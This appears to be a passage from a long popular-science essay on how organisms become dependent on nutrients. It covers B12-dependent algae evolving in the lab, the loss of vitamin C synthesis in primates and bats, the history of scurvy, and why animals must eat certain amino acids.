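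Waschina compared the amino acid concentrations that auxotrophs need with those found in nature. Soil and insect guts generally contain far more free amino acid than the laboratory mutants needed, whereas lakes contain at most about 4 micromolar and the *E. coli* mutants required at least 25. The comparison probably underestimates how well lakes can support auxotrophs, because the concentration in a laboratory culture is the whole supply for a day's growth, while in a lake other organisms may replace amino acids as fast as bacteria take them up.

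The number of auxotrophs in nature does not show how often losing a gene was an advantage, because a pathway can also decay when food reliably contains its product, as it does for animals and many bacteria. The advantages measured in *Less is more* also did not predict which auxotrophies were common among relatives of *E. coli*. D'Souza and Kost point to an example closer to their experiment. Other researchers have isolated both auxotrophic and self-sufficient strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where the mucus is rich in amino acids. These strains resemble the mixtures that evolved in the laboratory, but the lung supplies amino acids, so the auxotrophs need not depend on their neighbours.

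### Dependence through gene gain

Bacteria can also become dependent after gaining a gene from another species through horizontal gene transfer. Waschina cites an estimate that almost all the enzymatic reactions *E. coli* gained over the past 100 million years came from such transfers.

Gaining a gene can make an older pathway unnecessary. For example, a bacterium might build an amino acid from sugar in ten steps, while its neighbours release a waste product that is one step away from the same amino acid. If the bacterium acquires a gene for that step, it has two ways to make the amino acid. It can then lose the ten-step pathway through selection, drift or decay, and from then on it cannot live without the neighbours' waste. This dependence can arise even if the neighbours never leaked the amino acid itself.

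Low leakage is less of an obstacle on this route, because cells tend to keep the amino acids they need but have little reason to keep waste. In Chuang and colleagues' mixed cultures, the waste acids that *E. coli* released were enough to support a population of *R. palustris*. A biologist who measured only amino acid leakage could therefore miss a dependence on another substance.

A cell can also get more out of a small leak by taking up nutrients better. *Enhanced nutrient uptake is sufficient to drive emergent cross-feeding between bacteria* describes cross-feeding that emerged when *E. coli* was grown with ordinary *R. palustris*, which is not known to excrete ammonium. Only *E. coli* had adapted. A mutation in one of its regulatory genes kept an ammonium transporter permanently switched on, which probably allowed it to live on the little ammonium that *R. palustris* leaked. *E. coli*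 needed ammonium even before the mutation because it cannot fix nitrogen, but the mutation let it rely on a neighbour for the supply.

Something similar may have happened with adenine. In Chuang and colleagues' mixed cultures, *E. coli* acquired up to 40 copies of a stretch of DNA that includes *adeP*, a gene for importing adenine. Making extra AdeP protein did not by itself improve growth, so the benefit may have come from other genes on the stretch or required other mutations.

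Better uptake could make a later gene loss more likely, because losing the ability to make a scarce nutrient does less harm to a cell that is good at collecting it. The mutants in the microscope experiment had no chance to adapt in this way before they lost their genes. But making transporters also takes resources, so a cell that makes many more of them may use up much of what it would save by losing the pathway.

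## An alga that came to need vitamin B12

The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* turns down one of its genes when it has vitamin B12, much as *E. coli* does when it has adenine. Even so, one laboratory population lost that gene, and within a few hundred generations almost every cell in it needed the vitamin.

### Two enzymes for one reaction

Algae use B12 mainly to make methionine, an amino acid that every cell needs to build protein. The enzyme for the last step comes in two forms. METH needs B12 and METE does not, so an alga that has METE can live without the vitamin, but one that has only METH must take it up.

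*A new tool for engineering Phaeodactylum tricornutum* (2025) notes that no alga can make B12. Only some bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) can. An alga therefore comes to need B12 by losing the enzyme that let it live without the vitamin, whereas an amino acid auxotroph has lost the ability to make the amino acid it needs.

About half of algal species need vitamin B12 (171 of 326 in one survey). These species are scattered across the algal family tree, and close relatives often differ, which suggests that many lineages became dependent separately. Genomes support this, since algae that don't need B12 have a working METE gene, and several close relatives of *C. reinhardtii* that do need it have lost theirs. According to *Presence of vitamin B12 metabolism in the last common ancestor* (2024), the simplest explanation is that early eukaryotes, the organisms whose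 cells have a nucleus, had both METE and METH. Land plants and fungi then lost METH instead, so they have no use for B12.

METH is about 100 times as efficient as METE, so a cell needs much less of it. For one marine alga, researchers have calculated that relying on METE takes roughly 30 times as much nitrogen and 42 times as much zinc. *C. reinhardtii* has both enzymes, but when it can get B12, it uses METH and makes very little METE.

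### Seven hundred generations with B12

Helliwell, Collins and colleagues tested whether a supply of B12 could make this alga dependent on it (*Fundamental shift in vitamin B12 eco-physiology of a model alga*, 2015). They started 46 populations from a single colony and gave half of them 1,000 nanograms of B12 per litre, more than dependent algae need. Three times a week, they moved about 8,000 cells from each population into 2 millilitres of fresh medium. The cells could multiply about 750-fold between transfers, an increase that takes nine or ten generations.

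After 60 transfers, or about 600 generations, one of the 23 populations grown with B12 grew poorly without it. When the team spread cells from this population on plates that lacked the vitamin, some formed normal colonies and others formed only small ones. Cells from the small colonies needed B12 to grow in liquid. The team found no such cells in any other population.

In stored samples, the dependent cells made up 1.6% of the population after 40 transfers and 99.7% after 70. Their ratio to the other cells thus rose about 20,000-fold in roughly 300 generations, doubling about every 21 generations. To do that, they had to grow only about 5% faster. The team also regrew the sample from transfer 50, in which fewer than 30% of cells were dependent, at several concentrations of B12. The dependent cells spread again at every concentration of at least 200 nanograms per litre, so their first rise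 was probably not due to chance.

### How the gene broke and came back

The cause was a transposon, a piece of DNA that can cut itself out of one place in the genome and insert itself into another. This one, 238 DNA letters long, had inserted itself into the METE gene and introduced a signal that stops protein production early. The team could no longer detect METE protein.

A transposon can also leave a gene it has inserted itself into. On plates without B12, the dependent cells had formed small colonies by day 8, and three days later darker patches of faster-growing cells appeared inside some of them. These cells had lost the transposon, and their METE gene was intact again. Liquid cultures without B12 did not grow for five days, but then grew well because cells that had regained METE took over.

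Helliwell and colleagues recorded when these revertants appeared but not what proportion of cells reverted, so the experiment doesn't give a reversion rate per cell. Reversion was evidently common enough to rescue a small culture within a week.

The team also checked 11 small colonies that showed no sign of reverting after 15 days, and all of them still needed B12. In ten, the transposon was still in place. In the other, it had cut itself out imprecisely and left nine DNA letters behind. These add three amino acids to a part of the enzyme that hardly varies between species, and the enzyme doesn't work. This strain, later named metE7, has no transposon left to remove, so it can't recover in the same way.

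| State of the METE gene | Needs B12? | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | Not applicable |
| Interrupted by the transposon | Yes | Within days, if the transposon leaves cleanly |
| Nine letters left behind (metE7) | Yes | None observed |

The way the gene broke can therefore affect how long the dependence lasts. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that reversible insertions might help explain why closely related algae differ in their need for B12, since a lineage could lose METE while the vitamin is plentiful and regain it in a shortage. But once the unused gene has collected other mutations, removing the transposon no longer repairs it.

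### Was losing METE an advantage?

The revertants were also a useful comparison because they came from dependent cells and should have had the same other mutations, but their METE gene worked again. The team measured growth with B12 in ten revertants, ten dependent clones, ten clones from the same population that had never lost METE, and ten of the original alga.

The dependent clones grew about 9% faster than those that had never lost METE, but with so few clones this difference could have been chance. They also grew faster than the revertants, and that difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. The revertants and the clones that had never lost METE grew at almost the same rate, 0.144 and 0.146 per hour. Repairing the gene seems to have removed the advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from losing METE and not from another mutation in the same cells.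 All three evolved types grew faster than the original alga, so other beneficial mutations must have spread too.

It is much less clear what the cells saved. An advantage of 5% is 25 times the estimate for losing catalase in *Prochlorococcus*, yet METE was already almost switched off. Helliwell and colleagues doubt that the small amount of protein still being made was enough of a burden to explain the advantage. They suggest that even a little of the enzyme may do some unidentified harm.

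Genome comparisons had already linked the absence of METE to dependence on B12, but they could not show whether selection or decay had removed the gene, or whether a supply of B12 was enough to start the evolution of dependence. The experiment showed that a supply of B12 can be enough, and that a single mutation is sufficient to make the alga dependent. However, that mutation took hold in only one of 23 populations. *C. reinhardtii* had the lowest mutation rate then known in any eukaryote, and most new mutants would have been lost when the team transferred only 8,000 cells.

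### A supply that never ran down

The B12 in this experiment came from the medium, and the cultures contained no bacteria. The researchers renewed the supply three times a week, regardless of how many cells depended on it, so nothing stopped the mutants from spreading. They replaced nearly all the other cells.

Even in nature, a dependent mutant that replaces an alga with METE does not reduce the supply of B12, because the vitamin comes from bacteria, not from other algae. The mutants can run short only if they use the vitamin faster than bacteria release it, or if something disrupts the bacteria.

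The mutants also spread at a high concentration of B12, 200 nanograms per litre. *Vitamin B12 release through bacteriophage-mediated cell lysis of the marine bacterium Sulfitobacter* (2025) gives a range for the open sea that corresponds to at most about 120 nanograms per litre and often less than 2. Some lakes have less than 10. These figures may understate how much B12 algae can get, since cells take it up as soon as it appears, and there may be much more of it close to the bacteria that make it.

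Some forms of vitamin B12 are also less useful to algae than others. Helliwell and other colleagues (2016), in *Cyanobacteria and eukaryotic algae use different chemical variants of vitamin B12*, found that algae are far worse at using the form that cyanobacteria make, although some can convert it.

### Living on bacteria

Helliwell and colleagues also replaced the B12 in the medium with bacteria that make it. They first grew the mutant that still had the transposon alongside each of three soil bacteria. After a week, they could detect only revertants in the cultures with *Mesorhizobium loti*, and both revertants and dependent cells in the other two. *M. loti* evidently did not supply enough B12 to stop cells with a working METE gene from taking over. The stable mutant, metE7, could not revert, and all three bacteria kept it growing, though it reached a lower density than with added B12.

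In *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) investigated what limited metE7's growth. They grew the alga in light with *M. loti*, adding no B12 and leaving the bacteria only what the alga released as food. Over 20 days, metE7 grew more slowly and reached a lower density than its ancestor did with the same bacteria.

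*M. loti* can make plenty of B12 when it is well fed. Growing alone on glycerol, it raised the concentration in the medium to almost 1,000 nanograms per litre in six days. metE7 needs only about 10 nanograms per litre to reach half its maximum density in light. The alga also takes up the vitamin quickly. When added to medium in which the bacteria had grown, metE7 lowered the concentration from almost 1,000 to 400 nanograms per litre within 20 minutes.

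The team then added either B12 or glycerol to the mixed cultures to see which was in short supply.

| Added to the culture | Effect on metE7 | Effect on *M. loti* |
|---|---|---|
| B12 | About ten times as dense, starting within a day | No detectable change |
| Glycerol | About ten times as dense, after a delay of one or two days | About ten times as dense |

The alga was limited by a lack of B12, and the bacteria that made the vitamin were short of food. The first row also shows a weakness in the partnership, because ten times as many algae did not lead to more bacteria. An alga that grows well therefore does not increase its own supply of B12.

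The bacteria did not make more B12 in response to the alga. At similar bacterial densities, cultures with metE7 contained 45% less B12 in total than those without it. Removing B12 from the medium did not prompt the bacteria to make more. In earlier studies, *M. loti* made more B12 when grown with *Lobomonas rostrata*, a relative of *C. reinhardtii* that needs the vitamin in nature. *Lobomonas* may have evolved a way of stimulating the bacteria to make B12 that a newly dependent alga lacks.

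*How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities* (2016) proposes such a sequence, called "Foraging-to-Farming". An alga with both enzymes first uses B12 wherever it finds it. After long contact with bacteria that make the vitamin, it loses METE, and it may then begin to feed those bacteria to keep them nearby. metE7 has lost the gene but has not begun to feed bacteria.

### Better suppliers lose

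Bacteria that release more B12 might do better beside a dependent alga, because the alga would grow more and feed them more. Bunbury and colleagues tested this with two strains of *E. coli* they had engineered to make B12. One strain lacked a protein for taking the vitamin back up, and left about 50% more of it in the medium than the other.

After three days, the alga metE7 was more than 100 times as dense when grown with the leakier strain as when grown with the other. The leakier strain also benefited, reaching 1.6 times the density of the other strain.

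When both strains shared a culture with metE7, however, the leakier strain's share of the bacteria fell, whatever it had been at the start. The extra food from the alga reached the other strain too. The leakier strain also carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, which may have contributed to its slower growth. By day 9, the algal population had collapsed. Bunbury and colleagues think that leakier bacteria could outcompete others only where they live attached to algae or very close to them, so that they get most of the extra food themselves.

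### How much the bacteria get back

It is doubtful how much *M. loti* gains from *C. reinhardtii* at all. Bunbury and colleagues found that the bacteria grew denser with the alga than alone. Dupuis, Lingappa and colleagues (2024), in *Scarcity of fixed carbon transfer in a model microbial phototroph–heterotroph interaction*, used a different medium and found no significant difference between *M. loti* growing alone and with normal *C. reinhardtii*. (They call the bacterium by its newer name, *M. japonicum*.)

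Dupuis and colleagues also traced the alga's carbon by giving the cultures carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon and measuring how much of it ended up in individual bacteria. The bacteria took up some of it but made little new cell material. They kept dividing while barely growing, so they became smaller, which is a sign of starvation. They took up more of the alga's carbon under constant light than with a daily period of darkness. Dupuis and colleagues had expected the bacteria to do better with the dark period, because that is when the alga breaks down its stored starch and can release the waste products. The remains of dead algae in the culture were enough to account for all the bacterial growth.

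Even starving bacteria made enough B12 for metE7 to grow. A supplier may therefore get almost nothing from the alga that depends on it, and the alga has little influence over whether the supply continues.

### B12 exchange in other algae

Nobody has found a mechanism by which bacteria export B12. The 2025 paper on *Sulfitobacter*, a marine bacterium, describes how the vitamin gets out when viruses burst the cells. It also cites a finding that a third of the B12-making marine bacteria tested in one group did not share the vitamin. *Sharing Vitamin B12 between Bacteria and Microalgae Does Not Systematically Occur* (2022) reports something similar for the marine alga *Tisochrysis lutea*. Only a complex community of microbes relieved the alga's shortage, although it could also get some B12 from broken bacterial cells. A living bacterium that makes B12 therefore does not necessarily supply it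 to algae.

Other communities do respond to a shortage of B12. In *Multi-omics uncovers nutrient stress-driven interactions in a synthetic Prymnesium parvum holobiont* (2026), researchers grew the alga *Prymnesium parvum* with a chosen set of bacteria. When B12 was scarce, the bacteria that make the vitamin became slightly more common and increased the activity of their genes for making it, and the alga's growth recovered.

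Some algae may get vitamin B12 by eating bacteria. Ghimire, Sohrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Vitamin B12 Availability and Interaction with Bacterium Mesorhizobium loti Affect Growth*, note that more than 90% of surveyed mixotrophic algae, which feed as well as photosynthesise, need B12. Many of these algae eat bacteria, but it is unclear how much of their B12 comes from doing so. To investigate, the researchers grew the alga *Euglena gracilis* and *M. loti* together, and also on opposite sides of a membrane that lets B12 through but not cells. They also stained bacteria with a fluorescent dye to see whether the alga swallowed them. An alga that gets its B12 this way depends on bacteria as prey, and can get the vitamin even from bacteria that don't release it.

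## Vitamin C in primates, guinea pigs and bats

Most vertebrates make their own vitamin C from glucose, in the liver or the kidneys. Humans, guinea pigs and some bats cannot, because their ancestors lost the enzyme for the last step. These animals depend on food for a vitamin their earlier ancestors made, whereas algae never made the B12 they need.

### The last enzyme in the pathway

Vitamin C helps the body build collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums, bones and blood vessels together. Without it, people develop scurvy. Their gums bleed, old wounds reopen, and eventually they die.

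The missing enzyme is L-gulonolactone oxidase (GULO). It transfers two hydrogen atoms from a glucose-derived molecule to oxygen, producing one molecule each of vitamin C and hydrogen peroxide. In *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates*, Drouin, Godin and Pagé (2011) traced every known loss of vitamin C synthesis to the gene for this enzyme. This is probably because GULO only makes vitamin C, whereas losing an enzyme earlier in the pathway would also disrupt other functions. Species without GULO usually keep the rest of the pathway, according to *Multiple independent L-gulonolactone oxidase (GULO) gene losses and vitamin C synthesis reacquisition*.

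The GULO gene survives as a pseudogene, a recognisable copy that no longer produces a working protein. A working GULO gene has 12 exons, the stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for the protein. Monkeys, apes and humans have lost seven, while guinea pigs have lost two and part of a third. Both the primate and guinea pig genes have since accumulated so many mutations that nobody knows which mutation first disabled either one. Teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, lost GULO at least 200 million years ago, and their genomes contain no trace of it.

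Biologists can use the mutations in a broken gene to estimate when it stopped working. While a gene works, selection removes most mutations that change its protein but not silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged. Once the gene breaks, both kinds accumulate at the same rate. Suppose that protein-changing mutations accumulate at 20% of the silent rate in a working gene and at 100% in a broken one. If the rate in a lineage has averaged 80% since it split off 80 million years ago, its gene worked for the first quarter of that time and has been broken for the 60 million years since, because 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%.

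Drouin and colleagues cite estimates that the gene broke about 61 million years ago in primates and 14 million years ago in guinea pigs, both based on comparisons of working and broken genes. The primate date fits the family tree. According to *Vitamin C* (2025), lemurs still make vitamin C, but tarsiers, monkeys and apes do not. The gene therefore probably broke after the ancestors of lemurs branched off and before those of tarsiers did. *Conservation of a Chromosome 8 Inversion and Exon Mutations* (2024) describes shared damage in the remnants of the gene across these primates, including Neanderthals, which suggests they all inherited one broken copy.

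### Bats that still have the gene

Biologists long believed that no bat could make vitamin C, because a 1976 survey had found no GULO activity in the livers of 34 species. In 2011, researchers reported working GULO genes in two species, one that eats fruit and one that eats insects, though the genes were only a sixth and a quarter as active as in mice. Cui, Yuan and colleagues then sequenced part of the gene in 16 species and found it intact in 11 and broken in five (*Recent Loss of Vitamin C Biosynthesis Ability in Bats*, 2011).

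Drouin and colleagues believe that bats lost the ability to make vitamin C and that the two species later regained it, perhaps through mutations that switched a silent gene back on. Cui and colleagues argue that the ancestor of all bats could make vitamin C and that several lineages lost the ability recently. They reconstructed the enzyme of that ancestor, which lived about 58 million years ago, and found only two amino acid changes from the form in earlier mammals. The enzyme of the flying foxes' ancestor, which lived about 3 million years ago, had 13 changes.

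Recent loss is the better explanation for the bat species studied. A gene that had been useless for 58 million years should survive only in fragments, as it does in primates. In some roundleaf bats, even the broken genes have few protein-changing mutations relative to silent ones, so selection must have protected them until recently. In flying foxes, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations is higher, at 0.65, and is statistically indistinguishable from the 1 expected for a gene no longer under selection.

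Still, a gene that looks intact may not work. One of the flying foxes has no obvious break in its GULO gene, yet biologists have found no GULO activity in its genus. Cui and colleagues also read only six of the gene's 12 exons. Their bats came from Asia, Africa and Australia, but most of the bats known to lack the enzyme live in the Americas and could have lost it much earlier.

### Decay under a rich diet

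The usual explanation is that these animals ate so much vitamin C that losing GULO made no difference, and the gene decayed. Wild primates do eat a lot of it. Drouin and colleagues compare their intake with the amount recommended for adults in the United States.

| Animal | Vitamin C per day (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|
| Human, recommended | About 1 |
| Gorilla | 20–30 |
| Howler monkey | 88 |
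| Spider monkey | 106 |
| Jamaican fruit bat | 258 |

Drouin and colleagues also point out that no species known to lack GULO lives on a diet poor in vitamin C, such as seeds alone. The pattern would be the same whether the loss had been harmless or an advantage, because any species that lacked GULO and ate such a diet would have died of scurvy.

Hornung and Biesalski (2019), in *Glut-1 explains the evolutionary advantage of the loss of endogenous vitamin C-synthesis*, object that leaves, roots, insects and other prey all contain vitamin C, so if a rich diet were enough, many more species should have lost the gene. A rough calculation shows how serious this objection is. A population of N animals has 2N copies of the gene. If a fraction u of them break each generation, there are 2N × u new broken copies. If breakage does no harm, each new broken copy has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing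 all the others, so on average u replacements begin per generation, whatever the population size.

Suppose that u is one in a million and a generation lasts five years. A lineage for which GULO never mattered would then lose it after 5 million years on average, and would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of still having it after 60 million years. Most mammals have kept it, so losing it must have been harmful to them at least some of the time, probably because their food occasionally contained too little vitamin C for months. Neutral decay is therefore plausible for primates only if their supply was unusually reliable or they could cope with shortages unusually well.

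Hornung and Biesalski found a possible reason why some animals cope better. Human red blood cells have a transport protein, Glut-1, that takes in vitamin C after it has been used and oxidised, and the cells then restore it. In the laboratory, the vitamin C concentration in red cells from six people rose from about 36 to 90 micromolar in two hours, while cells from four pigs, which make their own vitamin C, took up none. The human cells released very little of it. Hornung and Biesalski propose that the cells instead pass on electrons, which restore vitamin C in the surrounding blood, and that this cuts the daily requirement about a hundredfold.

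They present this as the advantage of losing GULO, but an animal with both GULO and Glut-1 would get the same benefit from recycling. Glut-1 helps explain how primates survived without GULO, and it could have made the loss less harmful if they already had Glut-1 at the time. It does not explain why animals without GULO would outcompete animals with it.

### Pauling's streamlined mutant

In *Good Nutrition for the Good Life*, the chemist Linus Pauling explained the loss of vitamin C synthesis in a way much like the Black Queen hypothesis. He imagined an ancestor in a tropical valley where the fruit provided 10 to 15 grams of vitamin C a day per 70 kilograms of body weight. In his account, a mutant that stopped making the vitamin was "streamlined" and outcompeted relatives that still carried the machinery for it. Pauling thought animals had lost the ability to make other vitamins in the same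 way.

In *Evolution and the need for ascorbic acid* (1970), Pauling also reasoned that since most animals still make vitamin C, raw plant food must supply less than the best intake. He calculated that 2,500 kilocalories of such food, a day's worth, contains about 2.3 grams, and concluded that adults should take at least that much. But animals might have kept the GULO gene only as protection against occasional shortages, in which case their average diet would be a poor guide to the best dose.

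The saving can be roughly estimated from Pauling's own figure of 2.3 grams of vitamin C. Making that much takes slightly more than its own weight in glucose, which contains about 9 kilocalories, or 0.4% of the daily total. That is twice the saving estimated for catalase in *Prochlorococcus*. If that saving led to 0.4% more offspring, selection would easily outweigh chance in a population of 10,000.

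The actual advantage was probably much smaller. The mutant lost only one enzyme and kept the rest of the pathway. Hornung and Biesalski note that an animal eating plenty of vitamin C can also make less of its own and burn the glucose instead. Like *E. coli* supplied with adenine, it could then save most of the resources without losing the gene. Nobody can measure how much the ancestral primate did this.

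Pauling was also wrong about some of the evolutionary history. He dated the loss to 25 million years ago, which is too recent to explain why tarsiers share it. He believed that animals had inherited the ability to make vitamins from plant ancestors, but animals do not descend from plants, and the two make vitamin C by different pathways.

### Avoiding hydrogen peroxide

Making Pauling's 2.3 grams of vitamin C a day would produce about 0.4 grams of hydrogen peroxide as a by-product. Synthesis also uses up glutathione, another substance that protects cells from oxidation. An animal that gets vitamin C from fruit avoids both problems, so losing GULO could have been an advantage even if it saved no energy.

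Drouin and colleagues reject this explanation because bats and songbirds have regained the ability to make vitamin C, which selection should have prevented if making it were harmful. For bats, that argument fails if Cui and colleagues are right that the working genes were never lost. For songbirds, the evidence comes from mapping which species make vitamin C onto their family tree, where a gain in one branch can also be hard to tell from losses in neighbouring branches. Even a real gain would not rule out this explanation, since making vitamin C could be harmful on one diet and useful on another.

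A better objection is that the liver has plenty of catalase to break down the peroxide, and that an animal with enough vitamin C in its food could avoid most of the harm by making less of the vitamin itself. As with the saving in glucose, losing the gene would help only if it would otherwise stay active when the animal did not need it. Nobody has shown that well-fed animals without GULO do better than those with it.

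### Parasitic worms

*Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis protects from the pathology of a parasitic infection* (2025) gives the strongest evidence that lacking vitamin C can sometimes be useful. It concerns schistosomes, flatworms that live in the blood vessels of about 250 million people. The worms cannot make vitamin C and take it from their host. Without it, the organ that helps a female produce eggs does not develop properly. The eggs cause most of the disease and also spread the parasite, so an infected host short of vitamin C is healthier and infects fewer others.

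Most normal mice infected with schistosomes died, but only 5% of infected mice without the Gulo gene did, according to UT Southwestern's *Loss of vitamin C synthesis protects animals from schistosomiasis* (2025). Mice given no vitamin C developed scurvy, as The Star's *Why humans can’t make vitamin C in our bodies* (2026) reports, while those given it intermittently avoided both scurvy and death from the worms. Michalis Agathocleous, whose laboratory led the work, suggests that timing explains this, since the worms lay eggs every day but the host takes months to fall ill from a shortage.

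The protection comes from a shortage of vitamin C, which an animal without GULO can avoid through its diet. A monkey that eats 88 or 106 milligrams per kilogram a day presumably supplies its worms with vitamin C as well as a mouse with the gene does. Worms could have favoured the loss of GULO only if ancestral primates often went through lean periods long enough to stop the worms' egg production but too short to cause scurvy. Such periods are hard to reconcile with the idea that the primates' food was always rich in vitamin C.

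Deficiency shows no such benefit in other infections. *Vitamin C Deficiency Fails to Protect Mice from Malaria* (Herbas and Suzuki, 2010) reports that malaria parasites multiplied much as usual in mice that lacked both the gene and the vitamin. *Ascorbate deficiency increases progression of shigellosis in guinea pigs and mice* (Skerniskyte, Mulet and colleagues) reports that deficiency makes a bacterial gut infection worse. Agathocleous accepts that the loss may still have been neutral, since nobody can test how selection acted on primates tens of millions of years ago. Neutral decay needs the fewest assumptions and fits the ongoing losses in bats, but the evidence does not exclude a small advantage.

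### Nothing to stop the loss

Whatever started the loss of vitamin C synthesis, mutants without a working gene could replace every animal that had one, which doesn't happen with a leaky function. When bacteria share an enzyme such as catalase, the cells that don't make it stop spreading once too few cells do. A primate that made its own vitamin C didn't supply others, so the mutants lost nothing as such animals became rarer. They got the vitamin from plants and prey, which make it for their own use. Similarly, the alga that needed B12 nearly took over when researchers kept adding the vitamin.

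A growing number of dependants could in principle exhaust the supply of vitamin C by eating all the fruit, but fruit also provides energy. If a spider monkey needs about as much vitamin C for its weight as a person does, it could lose 99% of its vitamin C intake before running short, and it would starve long before that. A fruit shortage would also harm animals with GULO, because they need the energy too.

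A shortage of vitamin C would by itself favour animals with a working GULO gene, if any were left in the population, just as a shortage favours helpers among bacteria. No human has a working copy, and mutations will not rebuild the seven missing exons. When their diet lacked vitamin C, people could recover only by finding another source.

### Scurvy at sea

Failures in the supply of vitamin C became common once sailors spent months away from land, because their salt meat, dried peas and biscuit contained almost none. Pauling estimates that about 10 milligrams a day prevents scurvy, which is less than the amount in a quarter of an orange. Yet Drouin and colleagues attribute millions of deaths in human history to diets that lacked the vitamin. Scurvy typically appeared after about three months at sea, so sailors on short voyages didn't see the danger. On long voyages, people could blame the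 disease on many other things, including damp air, bad water and hard work.

James Lind, a surgeon on the British warship *Salisbury*, tested six remedies for scurvy in May 1747 on 12 sick sailors whose cases were as alike as he could manage. He kept them in the same part of the ship on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy. He described the results in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753).

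| Daily treatment for two men | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | One fit for duty after six days, the other recovering well |
| A quart of cider | Some improvement |
| Dilute sulphuric acid with spices and alcohol | No real improvement |
| Vinegar | No real improvement |
| Half a pint of sea water | No real improvement |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No real improvement |

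The fruit ran out after six days, but by then the men who ate it had clearly improved more than the others. Lind gave each treatment to only two men, so chance could have affected the result. He also did not assign the treatments at random, and gave sea water to two of the sickest men. Even so, his trial was good evidence that citrus fruit cured scurvy and that acid alone did not, since neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid worked.

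Lind still thought that scurvy had several causes, including damp air, rather than simply a lack of something in food. He recommended preserving the juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice generally until 1795, 48 years after the trial. Scurvy then became rare on its ships.

### From lemons to limes

In the 1860s, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and the way suppliers processed and stored it destroyed most of the vitamin. People often used the names "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably, and many doctors still believed that acid cured scurvy. The change seemed harmless because lime juice is at least as acidic as lemon juice.

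Hardly anyone noticed that the juice had stopped protecting sailors, because they no longer depended on it. Steamships had shortened voyages, so sailors reached port and ate fresh food before their bodies ran out of vitamin C.

Polar explorers still got scurvy. It broke out on a British naval expedition to the Arctic in 1875–76, especially among men hauling sledges. An official inquiry blamed the sledging parties' failure to carry lime juice, which gave people no reason to doubt the juice itself. But men on other expeditions fell ill despite drinking it, while explorers who ate fresh seal or bear meat stayed healthy. Seals and bears make their own vitamin C, and some of it remains in fresh, lightly cooked meat.

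This led doctors, who did not know about vitamins, to suspect preserved meat. Many came to believe that bacteria in badly tinned meat produced a poison that caused scurvy. This theory explained why fresh meat helped and lime juice did not. On Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which left Britain in 1901, the doctors inspected the tins carefully, but the men still got scurvy. They recovered after eating fresh seal meat.

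### The right laboratory animal

Scurvy was also hard to study because most animals do not get it. A rat fed on ship's biscuit, for example, avoids scurvy because it makes its own vitamin C. Until 1907, scientists thought that only humans got the disease, according to Stone's *The Natural History of Ascorbic Acid in the Evolution of the Mammals* (1972).

That year, the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs could develop scurvy too. They had been studying a form of beriberi among sailors, which other scientists had reproduced in birds by restricting their diet. Holst and Frølich wanted a mammal for similar experiments and happened to choose guinea pigs. The animals developed scurvy when fed only grain or bread, and fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented it. This suggested that the cause was something missing from the food rather than a poison in it.

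Researchers could now use guinea pigs to measure how well a food protected against scurvy, without waiting for a crew to fall ill. In 1918, a team in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective in guinea pigs as fresh lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that ships carried was almost useless. In 1932, experiments on guinea pigs showed that a substance Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated four years earlier prevented scurvy by itself, which identified it as vitamin C.

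## The amino acids and vitamins that animals cannot make

Most mammals still make vitamin C, but none can make all 20 amino acids in their proteins. Humans must eat nine: histidine, isoleucine, leucine, lysine, methionine, phenylalanine, threonine, tryptophan and valine. Nearly all animals share this list, and some also need arginine, as Pickard (2025) notes in *Five hundred million years of hunger*. Nutritionists call these amino acids "essential" because animals have to eat them, although cells need the other 11 just as much.

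Humans also need to get most vitamins from food, and some of these needs are much older than others. The ancestors of monkeys and apes stopped making vitamin C about 61 million years ago. The pathway for making riboflavin (vitamin B2) disappeared before the last common ancestor of all living animals, according to *Metabolic and Chaperone Gene Loss Marks the Origin of Animals* (Erives and Fassler, 2015). Animals, like algae, probably never made vitamin B12.

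### When the pathways disappeared

The closest living relatives of animals are the choanoflagellates, microscopic organisms that eat bacteria. *Gene family innovation, conservation and loss on the animal stem lineage* (Richter, Fozouni and colleagues, 2018) compared the genes of 21 choanoflagellates with those of 21 animals. About 1,645 gene families that predate the split between the two groups survive in choanoflagellates but not in animals. They include parts of the pathways for making all nine essential amino acids. The ancestors of animals therefore lost these pathways after they split from the ancestors of choanoflagellates, but before the living groups of animals split from one another.

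A 2011 survey, *Amino acids biosynthesis and nitrogen assimilation pathways* (Guedes, Prosdocimi and colleagues), placed the start of the loss slightly earlier, in the group that includes choanoflagellates. Few genomes from that group were available then. Richter and colleagues found that the first two choanoflagellates sequenced had lost unusually many ancestral genes, which may explain the difference.

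The date in years is less certain. Pickard puts the loss at 500 to 550 million years ago and suggests that the need to eat other organisms helped drive the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly. Trolle, McBee and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting essential amino acid biosynthesis in mammalian cells*, date it to more than 650 to 850 million years ago. The older date fits the genetic evidence better, because the common ancestor of the Cambrian animals must already have lacked the pathways. If that date is right, animals had depended on food for these amino acids for at least 100 million years before the explosion, so this dependence alone can hardly have caused the explosion.

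Other lineages have also lost the ability to make a similar set of amino acids. A 2006 study by Payne and Loomis, cited by Guedes and colleagues, found that some single-celled organisms need the same nine as animals. Pickard's examples are *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled predator, and the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which also needs serine. These losses were almost certainly separate from the loss in animals. Pickard favours a single loss in a shared ancestor as the simplest explanation, but fungi are more closely related to animals than either of these organisms is, and fungi have complete pathways, as choanoflagellates largely do.

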